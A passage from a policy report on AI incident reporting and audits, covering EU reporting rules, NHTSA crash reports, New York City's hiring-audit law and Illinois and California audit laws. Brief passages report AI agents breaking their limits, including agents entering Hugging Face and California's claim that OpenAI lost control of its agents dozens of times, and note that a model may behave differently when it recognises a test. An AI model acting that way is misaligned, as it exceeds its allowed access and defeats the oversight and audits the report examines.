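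The benefits agency's error, which stopped payments to 1,200 households, would come closer to being reportable under the EU Act than under the American state laws. The Act lists systems that grant or revoke public benefits as high-risk, and an error affecting 1,200 households might well count as large-scale. But to be reportable, the error must also breach EU law, and most benefit rules are national. The strongest argument for a breach would probably be that the error violated the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

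The draft sets a very low threshold for property damage, which can be serious if an item no longer serves its purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The threshold in California and New York is more than $1 billion. For critical infrastructure, however, the disruption must be irreversible, so a power cut that ends the next morning would not qualify under that heading, however many homes it affected.

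### One event, several reports

If the bedside monitor lost its connection because criminals had attacked the hospital's network, the same event could require reports under several laws.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reports in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity | Significant incident at an essential service | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice | The hospital |
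| GDPR | Security breach affecting personal data | 72 hours | The hospital, if the attack put patients' data at risk |
| Medical Device Regulation | Death linked to a device | 10 days | The developer, if the software is a device |
| AI Act | Death linked to a high-risk system | 10 days | The developer, if the software is not a device |

To limit duplicate reporting, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the developer of a system in one of the listed uses to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law if it already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The European Commission's draft applies this exemption broadly. It treats AI in the supply of water, gas and electricity as exempt because the NIS2 Directive and a law on the resilience of essential services already require reports. But those laws usually bind the company that runs the power grid, while Article 73 refers to the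 developer of the AI system. Under the draft, the two-day deadline for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure would rarely apply to the AI systems that run that infrastructure.

Reporting an event to one authority instead of two saves work only if that authority passes the report on. A device regulator that learns of the triage death may know a lot about heart monitors but little about how software handles missing data.

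### Keeping logs while minimising personal data

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a hospital has to keep useful logs without collecting or storing more personal data than it needs. An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day would log about 36,000 visits in six months, and nearly all of them would be of no interest to an investigator. The logs would contain health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data.

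The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by storing patients' identities separately from the technical details. The triage log needs to include the pulse, the blank oxygen field, the score and the software version, but not the patient's name. The hospital can replace the name with a code that authorised staff can match to the medical record after a death. The GDPR still applies to coded records if someone can link them back to a person, but a thief who copied the log alone would learn much less. The hospital could delete routine entries after six months and keep those connected with a death or a complaint for longer. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus also lets the office order a company to keep data needed for an investigation.

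Even when names are kept separate from technical data, someone needs to know the patients' sex and ethnicity to find out whether the software gives women or ethnic minorities worse scores. The Omnibus widened an exception that allows developers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it kept the original safeguards, which include deleting the data once the bias has been corrected. A hospital that found and fixed a bias might then have to delete the records that would show an authority how many patients the bias had affected. The hospital could keep totals for each group, which would show the scale of the problem but not allow anyone to trace the patients.

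## What five years of mandatory crash reports on automated cars show

Most AI reporting laws are too new to have produced much data, but companies in the United States have had to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, created this duty with *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The agency used an existing power to demand information from companies, so it did not need a new statute or a formal rulemaking. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

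The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, like the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive.

### The trigger

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before impact, and the crash had one of the outcomes in the table. A failed attempt to turn the system on also counts.

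| Outcome | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage | 15th of the following month | No report |
| First reports that NHTSA expects each year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

For automated driving, the main exemption covers minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one and the expected damage is $1,000 or less.

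The duty to report a crash doesn't depend on whether the system caused it. If a driver switches off the assistance 10 seconds before hitting a cyclist, the manufacturer must still report the crash. This avoids the arguments about causation that the EU's definition of a serious incident can lead to.

The deadline starts at "notice", which means any information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate, as an AI developer might under California's law, which doesn't define "discover". A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

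Companies use the form to report the vehicle's identification number, which kind of system was on, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, the damage, the worst alleged injury, what data exist, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions its maker designed the system for). The form also has a space for a written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the companies' names, whereas California and New York keep AI developers' reports secret.

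### What changed in 2025

Before the third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. They complained that they had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA accepted the complaint in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), because its own follow-up often began several days later and most companies contacted it directly about the worst crashes. A very short deadline achieves little if the regulator cannot act on the report quickly. It may be more useful for AI agents, because the damage they cause, unlike the damage from a crash, can continue after the company learns of it.

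The amendment also ended mandatory reporting of the most minor knocks and of tow-aways involving only driver assistance, and it stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. This saved work, but a missing report could now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to look for them. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319.

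Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays a Reuters report that the president-elect's transition team had recommended repealing the order as excessive. NHTSA kept it, and in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) declined to change it further for now. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

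### What the files contain

Some crashes are reported more than once, so the number of reports overstates the number of crashes. After removing duplicates, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) counted 2,450 automated-driving crashes from 2021 to August 2026. NHTSA expects more than twice that number of reports in a single year, so either it assumes very fast growth or its forecast is too high. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which also discarded records without usable injury labels or other necessary details, kept 1,477 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025.

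Researchers can largely correct for duplicate reports. Before the amendment, an operator and a manufacturer often both reported the same crash, and either might update its report. NHTSA assigns a common identifier to reports that seem to describe the same event. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that this identifier had missed only five duplicate pairs among 2,668 incidents.

Inconsistent entries cause more trouble. Some companies filed driver-assistance crashes as automated-driving crashes, and others did the reverse. When a car had no driver, Waymo entered "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, entered a code for remote operation. A researcher who searched for "None" would find Waymo's driverless crashes but miss Cruise's. The number of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 is either 456 or 576, depending on how "driverless" is defined.

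Many reports describe events that a human driver would not normally report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, has used the reports to compare highly automated vehicles with human drivers. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) writes that it excluded 25% of the unique records it examined because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest as less severe than crashes that people typically report to the police, which left about one in six records. The new $1,000 threshold removes some minor crashes, but IIHS is not sure that it matches the standard for police reports.

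The public version of a crash report often omits the most informative part. Companies may claim confidentiality for three items: the system's version, whether it was operating within its design domain, and the narrative. IIHS wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole narratives, and it questions why they redact road names that other crash databases include. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps properly claimed material confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. A company can therefore use even a weak claim to keep material from the public until the ruling.

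### Cars that report their own crashes

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars automatically send data to their manufacturer after a crash, but others send little or nothing, and the manufacturer has to wait for a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. Companies that own driverless taxis watch them closely, so detection is most uneven among privately owned cars with driver assistance.

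Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two cases from federal investigations of crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later, and of one in Philadelphia when investigators contacted the company a month after the crash. Ford was receiving data from its cars, but had not designed its data collection programmes to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA did not change its definition of notice.

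Tesla is at the other extreme, with more than 1,500 reported crashes by December 2024 and 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the files, according to the Reuters report. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road and collects more real-time crash data than its competitors. Its higher counts therefore do not show that its system was more dangerous than others.

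### Why counts cannot rank companies

A company whose cars drive more will have more crashes, even if its system is safer. A fair comparison needs a measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity each system had to crash. For cars, the usual measure is miles travelled:

crash rate = number of crashes ÷ miles travelled

Suppose Firm A has 120 crashes in 60 million miles and Firm B has 30 crashes in 5 million miles. Firm A has four times as many crashes, but Firm B crashes three times as often per mile, at 6 crashes per million miles compared with 2. The order does not require firms to report mileage, so a reader of NHTSA's files would see only the 120 and the 30 and would probably conclude that Firm A's system is more likely to crash.

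Dividing crashes by miles driven does not correct for differences in the share of crashes each firm detects. Suppose Firm B had instead driven 20 million miles. Its 30 reported crashes would give a rate of 1.5 per million miles, lower than Firm A's. But if Firm B hears of only half its crashes, its true rate is 3 per million, and Firm A is safer.

Crash rates also depend on where the cars are driven, since motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) warns that differences in driving environment, vehicle age and the definition of a crash can all prevent a fair comparison of rates.

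NHTSA says that it uses the order to detect defects early, not to score performance, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction between watching for incidents and comparing systems. A single severe crash can justify an investigation without mileage data. But without mileage, NHTSA cannot tell from the files whether a rise in a company's reports comes from a worse system or a larger fleet, and it needs to know that even to decide whom to investigate. IIHS asks for monthly mileage by location. NHTSA replies that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden.

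### A study that supplies the mileage

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which allows researchers to calculate crash rates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used crashes from NHTSA's files to compare Waymo's rates with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, a serious injury or an air bag deployment. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

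Waymo employees wrote the study, and the company paid for it and supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Outsiders can check some of the crashes against police records, but not the mileage. The study is still good evidence because its effects are large and other researchers can repeat the calculation. However, it applies only to Waymo, and companies with worse records have less reason to publish their mileage.

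Even 56.7 million miles is too few to say much about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the average human rate implies fewer than one expected death over that distance.

### Cruise's missing detail and Tesla's late reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA promptly, but its first reports left out the dragging, the clearest evidence of how the software had failed.

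California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the state's utilities commission later fined the company $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The settlement also required Cruise to report the number of its vehicles and their mileage, which the order does not require of any company. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

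The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing its permits, and with them its San Francisco business, cost Cruise far more. The case also shows how much the narrative matters, since every tick-box on the form could have been correct while the most important fact was missing. The public could not have noticed that gap in a fully redacted narrative.

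In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into numerous crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection, since fixed, had caused the delays. NHTSA sent Tesla a formal *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) in September. No penalty appears to have become public.

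The inquiry may depend on whether a company has notice of a crash when data about it reach its servers but nobody reads them. The order defines notice as information the company has "received", in any form, which suggests that the deadline starts when the data arrive. An equivalent rule for AI developers could have started the deadline for the Medicare breach in June, when OpenAI's systems recorded the agent's actions, instead of in August, when its staff found them. Such a rule would be harsh on a company with billions of records, but it would give companies a strong reason to search them.

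### Burden and confidentiality

Carmakers say the order costs them far more than NHTSA estimates. The agency allows two hours for each report and puts labour costs at about $2.4 million a year, or some $22,000 per company. In its *Public Comments* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that this leaves out the time companies spend examining crashes that they find they need not report. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers reported an average of 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year to NHTSA under other rules. If companies spent 15 minutes checking each of these, that would add 4,500 hours to the 8,084 that NHTSA allows for driver-assistance reports and updates.

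This objection is sound, but even if the true cost were five times NHTSA's figure, it would average only about $110,000 per company. The cost will rise, however, because about half of new 2025-model vehicles offered a form of Level 2 assistance.

The Alliance wants to exempt driver assistance entirely and shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, the figure in a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. NHTSA replies that driver-assistance reports have contributed to many investigations, and that 30 seconds allows for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which is in control. The Alliance also complains that the data mean little without mileage, but it does not recommend that companies supply it.

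Nobody has shown that the order prevents crashes. The Alliance says that NHTSA has not tried to compare the order's benefits with its burden. NHTSA can, however, point to its use of the reports in investigations, which had involved six companies by December 2024.

Companies say they redact crash reports to protect trade secrets. When the Washington Post sued NHTSA for withheld crash details, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. Buyers and regulators would want the same information. NHTSA generally responds that most crash details are already available from the police, and that a company must bracket only the specific words in a narrative that it considers secret. The rule is sensible, but IIHS's complaint that whole narratives are redacted suggests that NHTSA does not enforce it strictly.

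### What carries over to AI agents and chatbots

The order's mechanical trigger is its most useful feature as a model for rules on AI agents. A similar rule might require a developer to file a report whenever someone alleges an intrusion into a computer system that the developer's agent had been connected to in the previous 24 hours. The developer could dispute the cause after filing the report.

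The same trigger would fail for chatbots. OpenAI's figures on its users' mental health imply that ChatGPT has about 700 million weekly users. If one in 1,000 of them died in a year from any cause, more than 13,000 would die each week, most for reasons unconnected with the chatbot. If companies had to report every death that occurred soon after a conversation, the few relevant reports would be hard to find, so a chatbot rule needs to require some evidence of a link, such as a conversation about suicide. The company would also have to learn of the death. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, and NHTSA uses police reports, news stories and complaints to look for crashes that companies failed to report, but a harmful conversation may leave no trace outside the company's own records.

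AI has no obvious equivalent of the mile as a measure of use. Suppose two developers' agents each complete a million tasks in a year. Developer C's agents take 10 million actions, such as opening a web page or running a command, and have 20 control incidents. Developer D's agents take 60 million actions and have 30 incidents.

| | Incidents | Per million tasks | Per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
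| Developer C | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Developer D | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |

Developer C looks better per task and Developer D looks better per action. A customer who wants a job done may care about the rate per task, while an engineer looking for weak controls may care about the rate per action. Neither rate reflects what the agent can reach, though an action on a hospital's network can do more harm than one in a practice environment.

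California's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times therefore does not show that OpenAI is worse than a competitor with 10 known cases. OpenAI may have run more agents, given them harder tests or searched its records more thoroughly. For the most extreme outcomes, as with deaths in Waymo's cars, there may be too few events to calculate a meaningful rate even with good exposure data.

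Regulators can most easily require exposure data, such as miles driven, when they first set up a reporting system. After five years, NHTSA treats adding mileage to its reporting requirements as a costly change. An AI regulator could ask each developer for yearly totals of tasks, actions and hours of operation, separately for testing and public use, before there is agreement on which total to use as the denominator for incident rates. New York's office might be able to do this under its existing rulemaking power.

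## Regular audits: New York City's hiring law and the new audits of AI developers

A scheduled audit may find a fault that nobody has noticed, whereas a company files a crash report only after something has gone wrong. But the audit depends on the company accepting that the law applies to it. New York City has required bias audits of commercial hiring software since July 2023, and was the first jurisdiction in the world to do so. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and MLex (2026) quotes a policy analyst who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

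### Which hiring tools need an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adds that the employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result.

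The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give each candidate a simple output, such as a score or a ranking. It applies only if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city reads this narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

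Suppose three employers lease the same software for scoring résumés. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, so it needs no audit. The second gives the score 40%, the interview 30% and references 30%, so it needs an audit because the score counts for more than anything else. The third says its recruiters only glance at the score, which outsiders cannot check. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that a job seeker could meet the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one of them.

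### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women for interview, the selection rates are 30% and 20%. The women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. For a tool that only scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

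In federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common reason to investigate further, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

An impact ratio doesn't show how many people it is based on. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap as large as 60 to 40 only about 2% of the time. With 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance would produce a gap that large more than half the time. For this reason, the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous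 groups.

Employers that use the same vendor may also pool their data. Suppose one employer selects 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5, while the others in the pool select 280 of 900 men and 290 of 900 women. The published audit would show 300 of 1,000 selected for each sex, a ratio of 1.0, and the first employer's gap would not appear.

### What a missing audit means

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. Wright and colleagues, who organised the search, report that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses or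 shops.

The roughly 95% of these employers with no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count only the employers that comply, because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

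Consumer Reports wrote to employers to verify the findings, but the replies were inconclusive. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. If so, the law changed that company's behaviour in a way that a count of audits would miss. Another employer published an audit with a statement that the law did not cover its tool.

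The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had, for unknown reasons, taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

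An employer whose audit shows a poor result has good reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the published audit would be evidence for the plaintiff. Since the law offers no protection in return for publishing, a lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the fine.

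Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they knew to be public by early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, and the researchers reported extensive difficulty finding and archiving the documents. None of this evidence shows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

### An audit of the enforcer

In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. City staff had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The word "potential" matters because an outsider usually cannot establish whether the law covers a tool. But both teams faced that difficulty, so it does not explain why the comptroller's staff found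 so many more cases.

The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the compliance reviews and the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Relying on complaints would suit this law badly even if the city handled them well, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Wright and colleagues had heard of no complaints when they published. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

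Even with better enforcement, no one would know how many employers the law covers. The city could get a better estimate by requiring larger employers to file a short yearly declaration, including those that say they use no covered tool. The city could then investigate false declarations, and researchers would know how many of these employers said the law didn't apply to them. The drawback is a great deal of paperwork from employers that don't use covered tools. NHTSA made the opposite choice for automated cars in 2025, when it stopped requiring monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report.

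### Illinois requires audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first state to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to the same large frontier developers as California's SB 53, using the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. These thresholds are much harder to dispute than New York City's test of how much weight an employer gives a score, although outsiders can't see how much computing power a model took.

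A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review the framework yearly, report on each new model it releases and summarise its assessments of risk from internal use. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

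The audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, because that duty is in Section 15. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed the company's own procedure. The audit could entirely miss incidents far below the catastrophic level, such as the false police tip.

The audit's result therefore depends heavily on what the developer promised. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue after an alert about its agents. An auditor would find that the staff had complied if the framework left that decision to them. If the framework required them to stop the test, the decision would be a deviation, which the auditor would have to describe and explain if it was material. A developer that promises little can pass more easily, and the act sets no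 minimum for how cautious a framework must be.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state also receives the redacted copy, and if officials ask for access to the report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds. Officials can read the published justification for a redaction, but the section gives them no right to read the redacted text, even if they suspect it hides a serious failure.

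### California regulates the auditors

California has started by requiring a state agency to develop criteria, by 1 January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026, which reproduces the statute). Developers don't have to hire one. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, expects the scheme to work voluntarily, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

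A developer might volunteer for an audit for the sake of its customers or to help its position in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful company that pays for an audit therefore gets more legal benefit than New York City offers employers, though not immunity.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without registering, and anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official digests, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill also barred such jobs for 12 months after the audit, and barred auditors who had worked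 for the company in the previous 12 months. The final version still excludes an auditor whose employment ties would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but someone has to judge that case by case.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

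Two of the companies have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer instead of visiting once a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. As with the accord, the companies decide what these evaluators may see.

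| | Subject | Access | Frequency | Publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity | Details left largely to the auditor | Within the year before use | Results on the employer's website | Employer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with Section 10 and the developer's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Developer |
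| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors; no frontier developer has to hire one | By agreement | No fixed interval | Yearly report to the state on a designated auditor's methods | Client, at market rates under SB 813 |
| White House accord | Internal controls | No legal right | No legal interval | No legal duty | No legal rule |
| Embedded evaluators | Development of advanced models | What the developer allows | Ongoing presence | No legal duty | No legal rule |

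### Documents, queries, logs and staff

An auditor's conclusions are only as good as the evidence the company lets the auditor see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of Local Law 144, whose rules specify what to report but leave the auditor, or whoever sets professional standards, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer often can't help, because the vendor holds the software and its training data.

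An auditor of an AI developer can use documents to establish that a safety framework exists, that it covers the required subjects, and that someone signed a risk assessment before a model's release. Documents are easy to review and hard to alter once published, but they are weak evidence of how staff responded to an alert on a busy evening.

Querying a model tests its behaviour directly. The auditor can ask for help with a weapon, or give an agent a task and a tempting way round one of its limits. But finding rare failures takes many trials. If an agent breaks its limits once in 100,000 tasks, an auditor who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, while a developer that runs 10 million tasks should expect about 100 cases. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. And the version that an auditor queries may have safeguards that the internal version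 lacks. The agents that entered Hugging Face lacked such safeguards.

Logs and interviews are the only way to reconstruct decisions like the one on 27 June. An auditor could learn from the logs when the alert arrived and what the agents were doing, and from staff why they let the test continue. A sample is of little use unless the auditor chose it. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set the dates the study covered, which left out the June decision.

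The Illinois act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. Logs would seem to qualify too. The act doesn't mention interviews or a right to test the model, so an auditor would be wise to secure both in the contract. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits make sense for model weights, but if the developer also applies them to ordinary records, the auditor could lack the evidence to defend an unwelcome finding.

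### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required yearly audits of plants that could cause heavy pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants.

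They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants instead of being chosen by them, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers remeasured the same pollutants at some of the plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

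Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report an excessive reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from a few dishonest firms.

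Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator could impose severe penalties on the worst offenders. The experiment tested the changes mostly as a package, so it cannot establish how much random assignment or the second measurements would have achieved alone.

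### Auditors who depend on their clients

Illinois and SB 813 both forbid a fee that depends on the result of the audit. The ban is sensible, but Gujarat suggests it is not enough. Auditors there had a reason to write clean reports even without a contract that rewarded them, because a plant that disliked a report could hire someone else the next year. The same pressure would exist in Illinois, where the developer chooses the auditor and Section 10 does not set how long an auditor must stay or when it must leave.

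The pressure could be stronger than in Gujarat because there are so few clients. An audit firm that works for four frontier developers at equal fees would lose a quarter of that income if one of them left. A firm that values its reputation may resist, because a scandal could drive away all four. But without a second check, a misleading audit might never be discovered.

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Each developer could pay a set fee to the state, which would pay the auditor. California already plans to collect registration fees from auditors, though only to fund its register.

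Random assignment is harder because the pool of competent firms will be small at first and a developer has a legitimate interest in who sees its unreleased models. A state could assign firms from a list it had vetted and let a developer reject one for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. That would reduce the developer's control over the choice without forcing it to admit a firm it has good reason to distrust.

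A second check may be the most valuable measure, even if it covers only a small sample. The comptroller's review in New York, which worked somewhat like the second visits in Gujarat, showed that the city had missed much of what it could have found. For AI developers, a second team could re-examine one part of one audit each year, such as the response to ten alerts chosen at random. The developer would have to preserve the logs and the version of the model that the first team examined. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar figures, but two competent teams could still disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied". Re-checking would therefore work best on narrow factual findings, such as whether staff stopped a test after an alert.

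### Cost, expertise and the age of an audit

Cost is a weak objection to auditing frontier developers. If an audit cost $5 million, a high estimate, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with ten times the revenue. The burden is heavier for an employer that hires a few dozen people a year. Pooled audits let employers share the cost, which is the best argument for allowing them even though they can hide gaps.

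Finding qualified auditors is harder than funding them. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and many of those people work, or recently worked, for the developers. A strict ban on recent employees would protect independence but might leave too few auditors, which may be why California dropped its 12-month rules. Illinois bars any financial interest between the audit firm and the developer, and requires the report to disclose conflicts among the individuals who took part. A former employee who still holds shares in the developer might therefore be able to join the team if the report discloses the conflict.

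The yearly interval between audits is the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May 2026, but an auditor who came every January would not have learned of them until about seven months later, long after the Hugging Face break-in. A vendor of hiring software could likewise change its model the day after an audit, and employers could keep relying on the old result for up to a year.

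How quickly an audit goes out of date depends on what it examines. Impact ratios and test results describe one version of a system and may be out of date after the next update. A finding that nobody has the authority to stop a dangerous test stays true until the company changes its procedures. Yearly audits therefore make most sense for procedures and internal controls, which are what Illinois concentrates on. For behaviour that changes from week to week, it would be better to tie new tests to major updates or to check the system continuously.

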